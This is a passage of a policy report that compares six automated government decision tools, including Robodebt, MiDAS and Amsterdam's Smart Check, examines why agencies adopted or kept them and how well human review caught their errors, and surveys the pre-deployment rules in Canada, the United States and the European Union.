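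Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 the city had postponed it several times. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the council, Groot Wassink also announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks are the best way to learn whom caseworkers overlook and whom they suspect too readily. They would also provide a fair sample of ordinary applications, which Smart Check's training data lacked.

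The city council abolished the Participation Council in 2024 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Its successor has up to 12 seats, at least six of them for welfare clients or their representatives (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet*, 2025).

### Whether to try again

Smart Check's supporters thought the city had tried something, found that it did not work, and stopped before it could harm many people. Bodaar thought it had perhaps been unfortunate to start with one of the most complicated systems, and said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. De Zwart thought the city should not have tried at all. He said it had used every tool that responsible AI recommends on an idea that was bad to begin with, because it meant judging people by other people's past behaviour.

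In June 2026 Amnesty International took de Zwart's side more broadly, calling for a ban on government risk profiling and for agencies to stop it at once (van Trigt 2026, *Amnesty International*). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. Amsterdam's executive had opposed a general ban on algorithms in a letter to the city's audit office (Gemeente Amsterdam 2023), weeks before Groot Wassink stopped the project.

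The pilot does not settle which of them is right. One model, trained on 3,400 cases that staff had already found suspicious, did not choose cases better than staff did. A model trained on random checks might do better, but a more powerful one trained on the same labels probably would not. The Participation Council's objection, however, does not depend on the model's accuracy. If about 3% of applications are fraudulent, even a good model has to process the data of 97 honest people to find three dishonest ones, and whether that is acceptable is a political question. The councillors who might have answered it learned of the project when the developers had nearly finished.

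Amsterdam did keep algorithms that help people get money. The Algorithm Register's *Application form Bbz* entry describes a form for self-employed people that grants the benefit automatically when the answers are clear and sends every other case to an employee. Since July 2025, another tool has identified requests that qualify for local tax relief, with staff making the final decision, according to the register's *Discharge advice tool* entry. A wrong grant can still leave someone with a debt, but neither tool prompts a visit from an investigator. De Zwart had suggested going further, with an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied.

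## Why agencies chose or kept tools that fell short

Of the six agencies, only Amsterdam dropped its tool because of its own test results. Michigan's program made automatic fraud findings for 22 months, and Australia averaged incomes for more than four years. The Dutch benefits agency used its model for six and a half years and stopped mainly because it needed the staff elsewhere. The Home Office still uses its summaries, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs has declined to say whether it would keep using its script.

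| Case | Required fact | What the tool had | Stakes | Human review | Warning signs | Who bore the cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt (fixed rules) | Income in each fortnight on benefit | Employers' totals for a year or other long period | Debts, often of thousands of dollars | Usually none before a debt; staff who did take part also averaged | 2014 comparison in which 95% of averaged debts differed from the manual ones; legal advice | Recipients, and later the government through refunds |
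| MiDAS (fixed rules) | Weekly earnings, and whether a false statement was deliberate | Quarterly wages, ticked boxes or silence | Repayment plus a penalty of up to four times as much | None for automatic findings | Appeal rulings and consultants' reports from spring 2014 | Claimants |
| Dutch benefits model (risk score) | Whether an application met the legal conditions | Features of applications that staff had corrected before | Delayed payment, and sometimes repayment of a year's benefit | An official decided without knowing why the model had picked the case | A deputy ombudsman's questions in 2013; Deloitte's warning in 2016 | Applicants, and later the government through compensation |
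| Veterans Affairs script (language model) | What each contractor did, and whether staff could do it instead | The first 10,000 characters of the contract | Loss of hospital services | Staff reviewed contracts, sometimes within hours | 1,100 contracts valued at US$34 million each; answers of "not found" | Suppliers and hospitals; harm to patients disputed |
| Asylum summaries (language model) | Details and order of events in the claimant's account | The whole transcript, which the model shortened | Refusal of protection | Officials had the transcript but little time | 9% unfit in the pilot; 22% failed a first check in live use | Claimants |
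| Smart Check (risk score) | Whether a welfare application was correct | 15 features and the results of past investigations | An investigation and a delayed payment | One employee screened the flags, a second investigated and a third decided | More flags than before, and a reversed bias | Applicants whom the city investigated needlessly |

The people in the last column had little say in the choice of tool. Amsterdam's welfare recipients came closest to having a say, because their objections led the developers to remove some variables.

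The next table rates how well eight explanations fit each case. The ratings are judgements, and "none" means only that no published evidence supports the explanation. Inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands could compel witnesses, and Michigan officials testified in a lawsuit, so the records for those cases are fuller than those for the others.

| Explanation | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch model | Veterans Affairs | Asylum summaries | Smart Check |
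|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings counted on in advance | Strong | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| A deadline | Some | None | Strong | Strong | Some | None |
| Use of the data or model at hand | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | Strong |
| Burden of proof moved to the person | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | None | None |
| Loss of experienced staff | Strong | Strong | Some | Some | Strong | None |
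| Weak feedback | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | None |
| Suppressed or ignored warnings | Strong | Some | Some | Some | Some | None |
| Trust in a later human check | None | None | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some |

### Savings, deadlines and whatever was at hand

The Australian government budgeted for savings from its Robodebt scheme before anyone had tested the method. *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023) cites a forecast of A$3.7 billion in net savings over four years from 2016–17. Once a sum like that is in the budget, anyone who wants to stop the scheme has to say where the money will come from instead. In January 2017 the government credited the system with identifying close to A$300 million in overpayments, and the minister spoke of the sum as if the department had already recovered it. But when the department passed debts of A$955 million to private collectors,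 the recovery rate was about 11%.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme wrote of "the unreality of [the scheme's] projected savings". It recommended that departments proposing similar measures give the finance department their assumptions and data sources so that it could test their forecasts.

No comparable budget figure has been found for the other five cases, although money mattered in most of them. Michigan had laid off staff in favour of automated processing. In the Netherlands, the Tweede Kamer inquiry traced the incentive to look for fraud partly to "business cases" that relied on money recovered from wrongly paid benefits. The Home Office and DOGE also hoped for savings. Amsterdam gave up its projected savings, which shows that a forecast can encourage an agency to adopt a tool without forcing the agency to keep it. The risk of being locked in is probably greatest when the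 sum is large and the government has already announced it.

Deadlines shaped the first versions of two tools. Lavingia had at most two weeks before the contract review was due, and Dutch officials developed, tested and launched their model in four days. Robodebt also moved quickly through Cabinet. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, officials sent the proposal to the minister on 12 February 2015, and the budget committee approved it on 25 March as one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio. Ministers reading that many proposals would naturally rely on the officials' description of each one, and the description of Robodebt omitted averaging.

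But haste doesn't explain why agencies keep a poor tool after rushing to adopt it. The Dutch agency had more than six years to replace its four-day model. The Home Office took nearly two years to go from its first pilot to the rollout of the summaries, so lack of time cannot explain why it didn't run a larger test. Nobody has described a comparable rush in Michigan or in Amsterdam, which spent about four years on Smart Check.

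Most of the agencies built on something they already had. Australia and Michigan had wage reports that employers filed for other purposes, while the Dutch agency and Amsterdam had records of past checks. The Department of Veterans Affairs had a contract for an older OpenAI model. The Home Office fits this pattern less well, because GPT-4o was new when the first pilot began in May 2024 and became old while the department prepared the rollout.

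Legal and security limits can make the most readily available tool the only practical one. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built an assistant for staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The claims data could not leave the state's secure computing environment, so the researchers used open-weight models, which an agency can download and run on its own computers. The models they trained for the job were small. An existing system also attracts new customers. Kohl reports that MiDAS became the foundation of commercial software for other states.

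Amsterdam also used the labels it had, so convenience helps explain why all these tools fell short, but not why five agencies went ahead with them.

### Moving the work to the person affected

Clarke and colleagues quote a deputy secretary who told a Senate committee that, with Robodebt, the department was trying to eliminate the need for its staff to get information from employers. The information was still necessary, so recipients had to find it. People also had to supply information in Michigan, where failing to reply led to a finding of fraud, and in the Netherlands, where officials stopped benefits after parents sent incomplete replies.

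Treating a missing answer as an answer hides a capability shortfall well, because the program can always reach a decision and nobody in the office sees a pile of unfinished cases. A program that had to leave a case open until it received fortnightly wage figures would have made the problem obvious within a week.

At the Department of Veterans Affairs, some employees had 255 characters to argue for keeping a contract, so a badly worded sentence could count against a hospital service. In the asylum cases, the burden of proof did not shift, because claimants already had to establish their fear of persecution. Amsterdam's investigators gathered much of the evidence themselves, so a needless investigation took up staff time as well as troubling the applicant. This gave the city a reason to want fewer of them.

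Australia shifted the work while it had fewer people to deal with the consequences. Clarke and colleagues report that the department planned to increase its reviews from 20,000 a year to 783,000, while government staffing limits reduced the number of employees in its call centres and at its front counters. The staff union called this a "classic false economy" because experienced employees had to stop their normal work to handle disputes over wrong debts.

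Michigan's layoffs had a similar effect, and the Dutch inquiry found that years of cuts had damaged service. In Britain, asylum officials typically left after about 11 months. The Department of Veterans Affairs had a hiring freeze and planned large job cuts, although most of the contract managers who knew the suppliers were still there.

Losing experienced staff makes automation look necessary, and it removes the people who would notice that the output is wrong or who could take the work back. Amsterdam still had its caseworkers when its pilot failed. That may be the most important difference between Amsterdam and the other agencies, but one exception among six cases can't prove it, especially since the city had other reasons to stop the pilot.

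### Few corrections and ignored warnings

Agencies learned little from their mistakes because few of the people affected challenged them. People appealed or objected to only about one in 14 of Michigan's fraud findings and 4% of the Dutch model's selections. British officials seldom reported faulty summaries, and the only recorded corrections to the Veterans Affairs script were for flagging too few contracts.

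In Australia, recipients who did appeal often won. Clarke and colleagues count ten tribunal decisions against the department before March 2017, within six months of the main rollout. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that both departments set up systems to alert senior officials to important tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level rulings on social security.

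The department could have suspected a problem from its own figures, without relying on appeals. Clarke and colleagues infer from evidence to the Senate that when officers investigated mismatches by hand, only about a quarter of the people they investigated owed money. Under the online system, 80% of letters ended in a debt. Officers had already examined the most suspicious files, so the proportion should have fallen. The government instead presented the number of notices as a success and considered extending the system to age and disability pensions.

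Amsterdam did not depend on complaints, because its investigators re-examined the applications that the model flagged.

Deliberate concealment is well documented only in Australia. In a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, the royal commission described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and linked officials' behaviour to ministers "on a quest for savings". It also named four bodies that should have hindered the scheme but did not: the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner, and the office that coordinates the government's legal services.

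Other agencies received warnings and carried on. Michigan did not act on its policy chief's advice or its consultants' reports, and the Dutch agency kept its nationality indicator for five years after a deputy ombudsman questioned it. DOGE and the Veterans Affairs leadership overruled staff who objected to particular cancellations. The Home Office published its pilot's error rate, then rolled out the summaries without the specialist check that had caught the errors.

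This limits what rules against concealment can be expected to achieve. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no new recommendations in 2026 because the government had already carried out the royal commission's proposals on budget procedure and on agencies' responses to the Ombudsman. Those changes should make it harder to hide a legal objection from Cabinet, but they would do much less to stop a department that publishes a bad result and goes ahead anyway.

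### What an error costs the agency

A poor tool can look cheap to an agency. Suppose, for example, that an automated decision costs 5, in any currency, and is wrong 40% of the time. Each person the agency wrongs loses 3,000 through missed rent, lost time and other harm. Only 5% of them win an appeal, and each successful appeal costs the agency 1,000.

The agency spends 500 on deciding 100 cases. It wrongly decides against 40 people, and two of them win appeals that cost the agency a total of 2,000. The agency therefore spends 2,500, or 25 per case. The 40 people lose a total of 120,000, which brings the combined cost to them and the agency to 1,225 per case.

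Now suppose an officer decides the same cases at a cost of 200 each and is wrong 2% of the time. Appeals are so rare that they add only 1 to the average cost per case.

| Average per case | Automated decision | Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Making the decision | 5 | 200 |
| Successful appeals | 20 | 1 |
| Total for the agency | 25 | 201 |
| Losses of the people wronged | 1,200 | 60 |
| Total for everyone | 1,225 | 261 |

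The agency saves 176 per case by automating, while the people it decides about lose an extra 1,140. A manager who looks only at the agency's budget will choose the tool and can honestly report a saving. Appeals alone would change that choice only if more than half of the people wronged won one.

In this example, a tool that was wrong less than about 8% of the time would have a lower total cost to everyone than the officer, because the officer's salary is also an expense. At a 40% error rate, no plausible saving on salaries makes up for the harm.

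The incentive is worse when the agency collects a false debt from the person, because each mistake then brings in money. Michigan came close to this, as the growth of its penalty fund showed.

Costs that an agency has avoided can return, as they did in Australia. Clarke and colleagues put the net cost of Robodebt at about A$3 billion, far above the A$565 million loss the royal commission calculated, so the two figures evidently cover different things. But most of the cost came at least four years after Cabinet approved the plan. Even then, the first class action paid 54% of recipients less than A$300 and a quarter less than A$50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The much larger settlement of 2026 came more than a decade after the first averaged debts.

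### Whether officials catch a tool's mistakes

Officials in Britain, the Netherlands and the Department of Veterans Affairs defended their tools by pointing out that people made the decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that rely on this safeguard. Some restrict only fully automated decisions, so an agency can comply by having a clerk approve every output. Others leave the final judgement to an official. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight by someone who can reject the output, understands how the tool works and considers other information.

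Green argues that research gives little reason to expect any of these forms of human oversight to work reliably. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, frequently to detain people whose scores supported release. Showing people an explanation of a prediction can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. Green adds that a promise of human oversight makes a poor tool easier to adopt and shifts blame for its errors from the managers who chose it to the frontline staff who use it.

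*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 125 caseworkers from non-profit groups in Los Angeles answered difficult questions about food benefits. Caseworkers without help got 49% right, and those who saw suggestions from a chatbot that was 96% to 100% accurate scored 27 percentage points higher. When the chatbot's suggestion was wrong, accuracy was 18 points lower than among caseworkers who saw no suggestion. On easy questions, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by about two-thirds.

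The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its true accuracy (0.04). They followed good and bad chatbots about equally often, which suggests that a human check adds little when the official does not already know the answer. Even the worst chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 8 percentage points, because the caseworkers did so badly on their own. However, Gosciak and colleagues chose hard questions and did not let them look anything up, so staff with a manual might do better.

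People also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and US Military Academy cadets did so in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with an AI's help. They changed their minds to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, and in 38 of those they had been right the first time. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent, but it made them larger, which matters for officials with a backlog.

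Officials' good intentions do little to correct a tool's faults if they can't see them. In the experiment behind EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (1,411 of them, according to the European Commission) received AI recommendations on hiring and lending. They followed a discriminatory AI as readily as one programmed to be fair. The Dutch officials were in a similar position, since they knew neither the score nor the indicators behind it.

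Omissions matter most for the asylum summaries. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who planted mistakes in AI-drafted messages to patients. Doctors reviewing the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and about the same share of the omissions. Using a second language model as the checker might not solve this. In the paper's own tests on clinical notes, models were especially poor at noticing what a note had left out, and none of five kinds of remedy made them reliable enough to use.

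Users' approval of a tool is also weak evidence that it works. All eight Colorado adjudicators in the trial by Magesh and colleagues found their assistant useful, and it produced better drafts than the questionnaires the agency had sent in the past. But reviewers who did not know which drafts were which saw no clear difference in quality between those the adjudicators wrote with the assistant and those they wrote without it. The assistant saved an average of four seconds a draft. The Home Office's survey, in which 65% of respondents wanted to keep using the summaries, is therefore weak evidence that the summaries work. The Colorado trial was small, and the tool did seem to help two adjudicators whose drafts had been weaker.

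The best evidence for human review comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial on 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, and for some reports they could also consult a risk score from 1 to 20. Children in the reports with an available score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The tool's developer leads the research programme that includes the study, but Grimon and Mills registered the trial in advance and took the outcomes from hospital records.

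The social workers compared the score, which summarised the family's history, with the new allegation, which the score did not cover. Grimon and Mills estimate that this combination worked better than either the score or the workers alone. The teams had information that the tool lacked and could argue with colleagues, and they were only deciding whether to start an investigation.

A tool's design can also help reviewers. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who has not answered a lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps reviewers check whether the creditor's papers support the claim. The tool pointed reviewers to the relevant documents, whereas the asylum summaries in the Home Office pilot had no references to the transcript. With the tool, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took over 25% less time on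 each requirement. They checked the evidence even though the other side was silent, which Robodebt and MiDAS failed to do.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reasonably concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) adds that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. Its experiment covered one model and did not observe any reviewers, but the point matters in Michigan's case because the state's program decided which cases an investigator would see.

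A simple program can invite as much trust as a sophisticated one. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool whose entry in a public algorithm register says that caseworkers have the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", partly because caseworkers may assume that a tool that only applies the law cannot be biased. Robodebt's arithmetic also looked neutral, but the paper describes a possible problem and does not measure it.

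Stale data may also have been a factor in a far graver incident, a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026. In Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system helped US forces choose targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026, so the strike does not count as evidence here.

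### Three rival explanations

Perhaps the tools did what the people who ordered them wanted. The best support for this comes from Michigan, where the state sought bids for a system that would make decisions without staff, and its consultants thought staff were too reluctant to find fraud. Kohl reports the vendor's claim that the program worked as the state intended and that officials asked about turning it off only after newspapers covered the story. The vendor had an interest in saying so, and the agency's director gave a different account.

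Some agencies may have wanted a harsh tool. Australia's budget announcement of May 2015 promised "a strong welfare cop on the beat". At the Department of Veterans Affairs, someone at DOGE complained that the script was not aggressive enough. But Australian officials hid averaging from Cabinet, which suggests they doubted that ministers would accept it. Even where this explanation is right, the tool still fell short of the decision the law required, and its owners did not want to improve it.

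The law was most clearly at fault in the Netherlands. The Tweede Kamer inquiry found that some errors in the legislation had lasted almost two decades, and even a perfect risk model would not have corrected them. Michigan's law set the fourfold penalty and the 30-day limit on appeals, but it also required proof of intent, and the agency ignored that requirement. Australian law favored the recipients, although Parliament weakened their protection in 2016 by abolishing a six-year limit on court action to recover benefit debts. The royal commission wanted to restore that limit. In the other three cases, no flaw in the law explains much.

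Some agencies may also have made a reasonable bet on a cheap filter. In the invented example, if the tool only screens cases, at 5 each, and sends one in ten to an officer, the agency pays about 25 per case, the same as for automatic decisions and their appeals. The officer wrongs far fewer people, so the total cost to everyone is about 31 per case, plus the cost of any errors the filter misses. Australia's data matching before 2015 worked roughly like this.

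*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system for US food benefits in which an AI flags likely payment errors and staff check them. If staff checked only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions would reach the target for payment errors with an AI that caught 60% of the errors it could detect, and 21 would with an AI that caught all of them. If staff also reviewed other cases in the ordinary way, those numbers would rise to 25 and 27. Adding ordinary review therefore made more difference than improving the AI, though this result depends on assumed rates of detection and correction.

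Amsterdam is the clearest example of a reasonable risk, because the city kept the stakes low, measured the result and could accept failure. The Dutch agency's original plan to catch errors before they grew into debts was sensible too, but nobody properly checked whether the model caught them. Lavingia's list could have worked as a rough filter if contract managers had had weeks to examine it.

The Home Office's pilot was also a risk worth taking, because specialists read every summary and so a bad one harmed no claimant. But in live use the department checked well under 1% of the summaries, and nobody knows how many of the others have misled an official.

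## What current rules require before an agency relies on a tool

No regulator stopped the Home Office from putting its summary tool into general use. Canada, the United States and the European Union have rules on what an agency must do before it relies on such a tool, and Australia has promised some. Most of these rules require agencies to assess risks, keep officials involved and inform the public. To prevent agencies from using tools that aren't capable enough for the decision, they would also have to make agencies show that a tool receives the facts the decision requires and can judge them correctly.

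Most of the six systems are older than the rules, and one country's rules do not bind another's agencies. The useful question is therefore whether each set of rules would cover a similar system if an agency in that country started it today.

### Canada: a questionnaire and four levels

Canada's main rules are in the 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for federal departments. The directive covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes programs that only follow fixed rules. About 97 institutions must comply, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

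The secretariat consulted on changes in autumn 2024 in its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), and the latest revision followed in June 2025. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada. The clauses quoted here are from the 2023 version, and the revision renumbered some of them. The secretariat's October 2025 guidance still lists testing, monitoring and a route of appeal as duties at every level.

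Before a system goes into use, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, officials answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 75. If the precautions earn at least 80% of their maximum, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels: I up to 25%, II up to 50%, III up to 75%, and IV above that.

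| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | An official | An official |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

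At levels III and IV, the department must also explain each refusal to the person concerned. At level I, it can publish a general explanation of common results.

The line between levels II and III matters most, because a program can decide cases alone only up to level II. Suppose a benefits system scores 90 points for risk, or 53%, which is level III. If the department takes enough precautions on consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is level II. The department then no longer needs an official to make the final decision or its head to approve the system. The precautions may well make the system safer, but they do not make a wrong refusal any less harmful to the applicant.

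The weighting also limits how much the stakes affect the score. Questions about the type of decision and its effects on people carry 60 of the 169 points, while questions about data carry 55. A system with the worst possible answers on the decision and its effects, and no points elsewhere, would score 36%, which is level II. Few real systems would score nothing elsewhere, but this one would need about 27 of the 109 points available on other subjects before the directive required a person to make the decision.

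The secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. On risk questions, this rewards ignorance, because a department that has never studied how long the harm from a wrong decision lasts can score lower than one that has.

### "Relevant, accurate, up-to-date"

The directive's data-quality clause comes closest to requiring the facts a decision needs. Departments must validate that the data a system uses are "relevant, accurate, up-to-date", but not that they are as detailed as the law requires for the decision. A strict reading of "relevant" would have ruled out Robodebt's yearly income totals. But a department could also argue that income is relevant to an income-tested benefit, that employers reported the totals accurately and that the figures were recent.

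The directive says less about whether the system judges the data correctly. Before launch, departments must have processes to test the data and the model for "unintended biases and other factors that may unfairly impact the outcomes". They must also monitor results to verify that the system complies with the programme's legislation, but this happens after people have started receiving decisions. The scope guide advises departments to test a system's efficacy and validity, but this is guidance rather than a requirement.

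A senior official, usually the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme, is responsible for compliance, and the secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees departments. The Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure the law on financial administration allows. Departments can ask a central review board for an exception. The directive gives people who receive a decision whatever appeal already exists, and there is no separate penalty for a department that skips the assessment.

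### How well Canadian departments comply

In 2021, The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* found that departments had completed the assessment for only two tools. A draft internal review had called the rules too narrow, partly because they covered only decisions about members of the public. The current guide also covers federal employees. The number of assessments rose slowly, to 18 by the time The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* appeared.

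The government's AI register contained over 400 systems from 42 institutions when it opened in November 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Many of these systems do not need an assessment, so the total of 18 assessments is not by itself evidence of widespread neglect. An assistant that searches a department's own manuals, for example, does not make decisions about anyone. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and found that departments used 86% of the systems internally and that about 44% were still in development.

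Readers cannot tell from the register how many impact assessments are missing, because the fields that Das and colleagues list include the supplier, the data sources and the intended results, but not the assessment. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa had suggested linking the register to the assessments, and noted that only some of them were on the public portal where they belong. Most of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies do not appear in the register, though some of those may use no AI.

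For 24.4% of the systems, the register does not specify the data used. Entries rarely describe how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures, and many do not mention that the system could make errors. These gaps make it harder for an outsider to judge whether a tool is capable enough, since that requires knowing at least what data it uses.

Departments' own reports are more favourable. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), the immigration department's reply to a parliamentary question, records a perfect score for following the directive and no finding against the department or any employee. The department had also published more assessments than any other. The score shows that the department filled in the forms and published them, which has some value, but it doesn't measure how often the department's tools were right.

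Ontario has its own directive. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined a service that uses facial recognition to verify people's identity, and found that the responsible ministry had not addressed gaps in the supplier's test reports.

### United States: "model capability"

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), governs how federal agencies use AI. OMB's director issued it on 3 April 2025, about two weeks after Lavingia wrote his contract script, and it replaced a similar memorandum from the Biden administration. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* covers it together with M-25-22, a memorandum on buying AI.

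The strictest duties apply to high-impact AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health or access to government services. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including deciding who gets or keeps a benefit, detecting fraud against government services, imposing benefit-related penalties, and preparing risk assessments of asylum seekers. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing. Having an official involved does not by itself take a use out of the category.

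Before it deploys high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. It must also write an impact assessment that covers "the quality and appropriateness of the relevant data and model capability". Of all the rules, this requirement comes closest to making an agency check whether a tool is capable enough. The agency must summarise the data used to train, test and operate the tool and assess whether they are fit for the purpose. An official who had to record that a contract tool reads only the opening pages would at least have had to explain why that was enough.

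The assessment must compare the AI's expected benefits with existing agency processes, as Amsterdam did when it compared its tool with caseworkers. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the tool's performance, including changes in the data or context of use that could show the model is out of date. Staff need training on the particular system, and people affected should have timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

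OMB does not set a minimum accuracy. If high-impact AI is "not performing at an appropriate level", the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until it complies, but the agency decides what level is appropriate. The reviewer works for the same agency and can record concerns but cannot block the launch. A good reviewer might still have stopped the contract script within an hour by looking at the contract values it produced.

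Agencies can avoid the minimum practices in two ways. The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Pilots of limited scale and duration are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible. Canada does not exempt pilots that contribute to decisions about real people. Its rules would have covered the 2015 Robodebt pilot, which involved real recipients, while the US rules could have exempted it.

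The rules on buying AI are more relevant to the problem of old models. M-25-22 covers new federal purchases, and M-25-21 encourages agencies to test products in real-world conditions, document their limits and consider contract terms that prioritise continuous improvement. An agency with such a contract would be less likely to be left with an old model it can't replace, but these parts of M-25-21 are recommendations. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, found earlier that agencies and suppliers struggled to tell when in a purchase they should assess the risks.

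Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the minimum practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. There is no known government-wide audit of how many met the deadline. OMB can ask for the documents, but outsiders have to judge compliance agency by agency, using the annual AI inventory and the waiver summaries that each agency must publish. An inventory can be poor evidence because it may be out of date, as the one at the Department of Veterans Affairs was.

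People harmed by a tool cannot enforce the memorandum, which "does not create rights or obligations for the public". They can still challenge the decision under other laws, as claimants did in Michigan.

### European Union: stronger duties that have not begun

The main requirements of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, apply to high-risk systems. These include AI that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. They also include AI that helps authorities examine asylum applications.

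The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Providers must train and test their systems on suitable data, achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and state that level in the instructions for use. Under Article 26, a deployer that controls the input data must ensure that they are "relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose". This is stronger than the Canadian clause because it ties the input data to the agency's use of the tool. A city that builds its own model, as Amsterdam did, would have both sets of duties.

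Providers must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The old Dutch benefits model could hardly have met these requirements, because the officials who received its selections saw neither the score nor the reasons.

Public bodies must also assess how most listed systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. They have to identify who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how officials will oversee the system and what will happen if harm occurs. The assessment does not have to include a measured error rate. The agency notifies the national regulator of the results but does not need its approval.

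For benefits and asylum systems, providers generally certify their own compliance. National regulators can investigate, demand corrections and withdraw a system from use. Fines for breaches of these duties can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, but each country decides how far its public authorities can be fined. Someone who receives an adverse decision will have a right to an explanation of the part the system played. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) discusses this right alongside existing data protection law. An explanation can reveal a shortfall even if nobody tested for one. For example, a debt notice showing Robodebt's calculation might have revealed its flaw.

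None of these high-risk duties yet applies, so agencies can still choose tools without meeting them. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply to listed uses such as benefits and asylum from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. There was some reason for the delay, because the technical standards that would help developers determine what counts as appropriate accuracy were late. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line.

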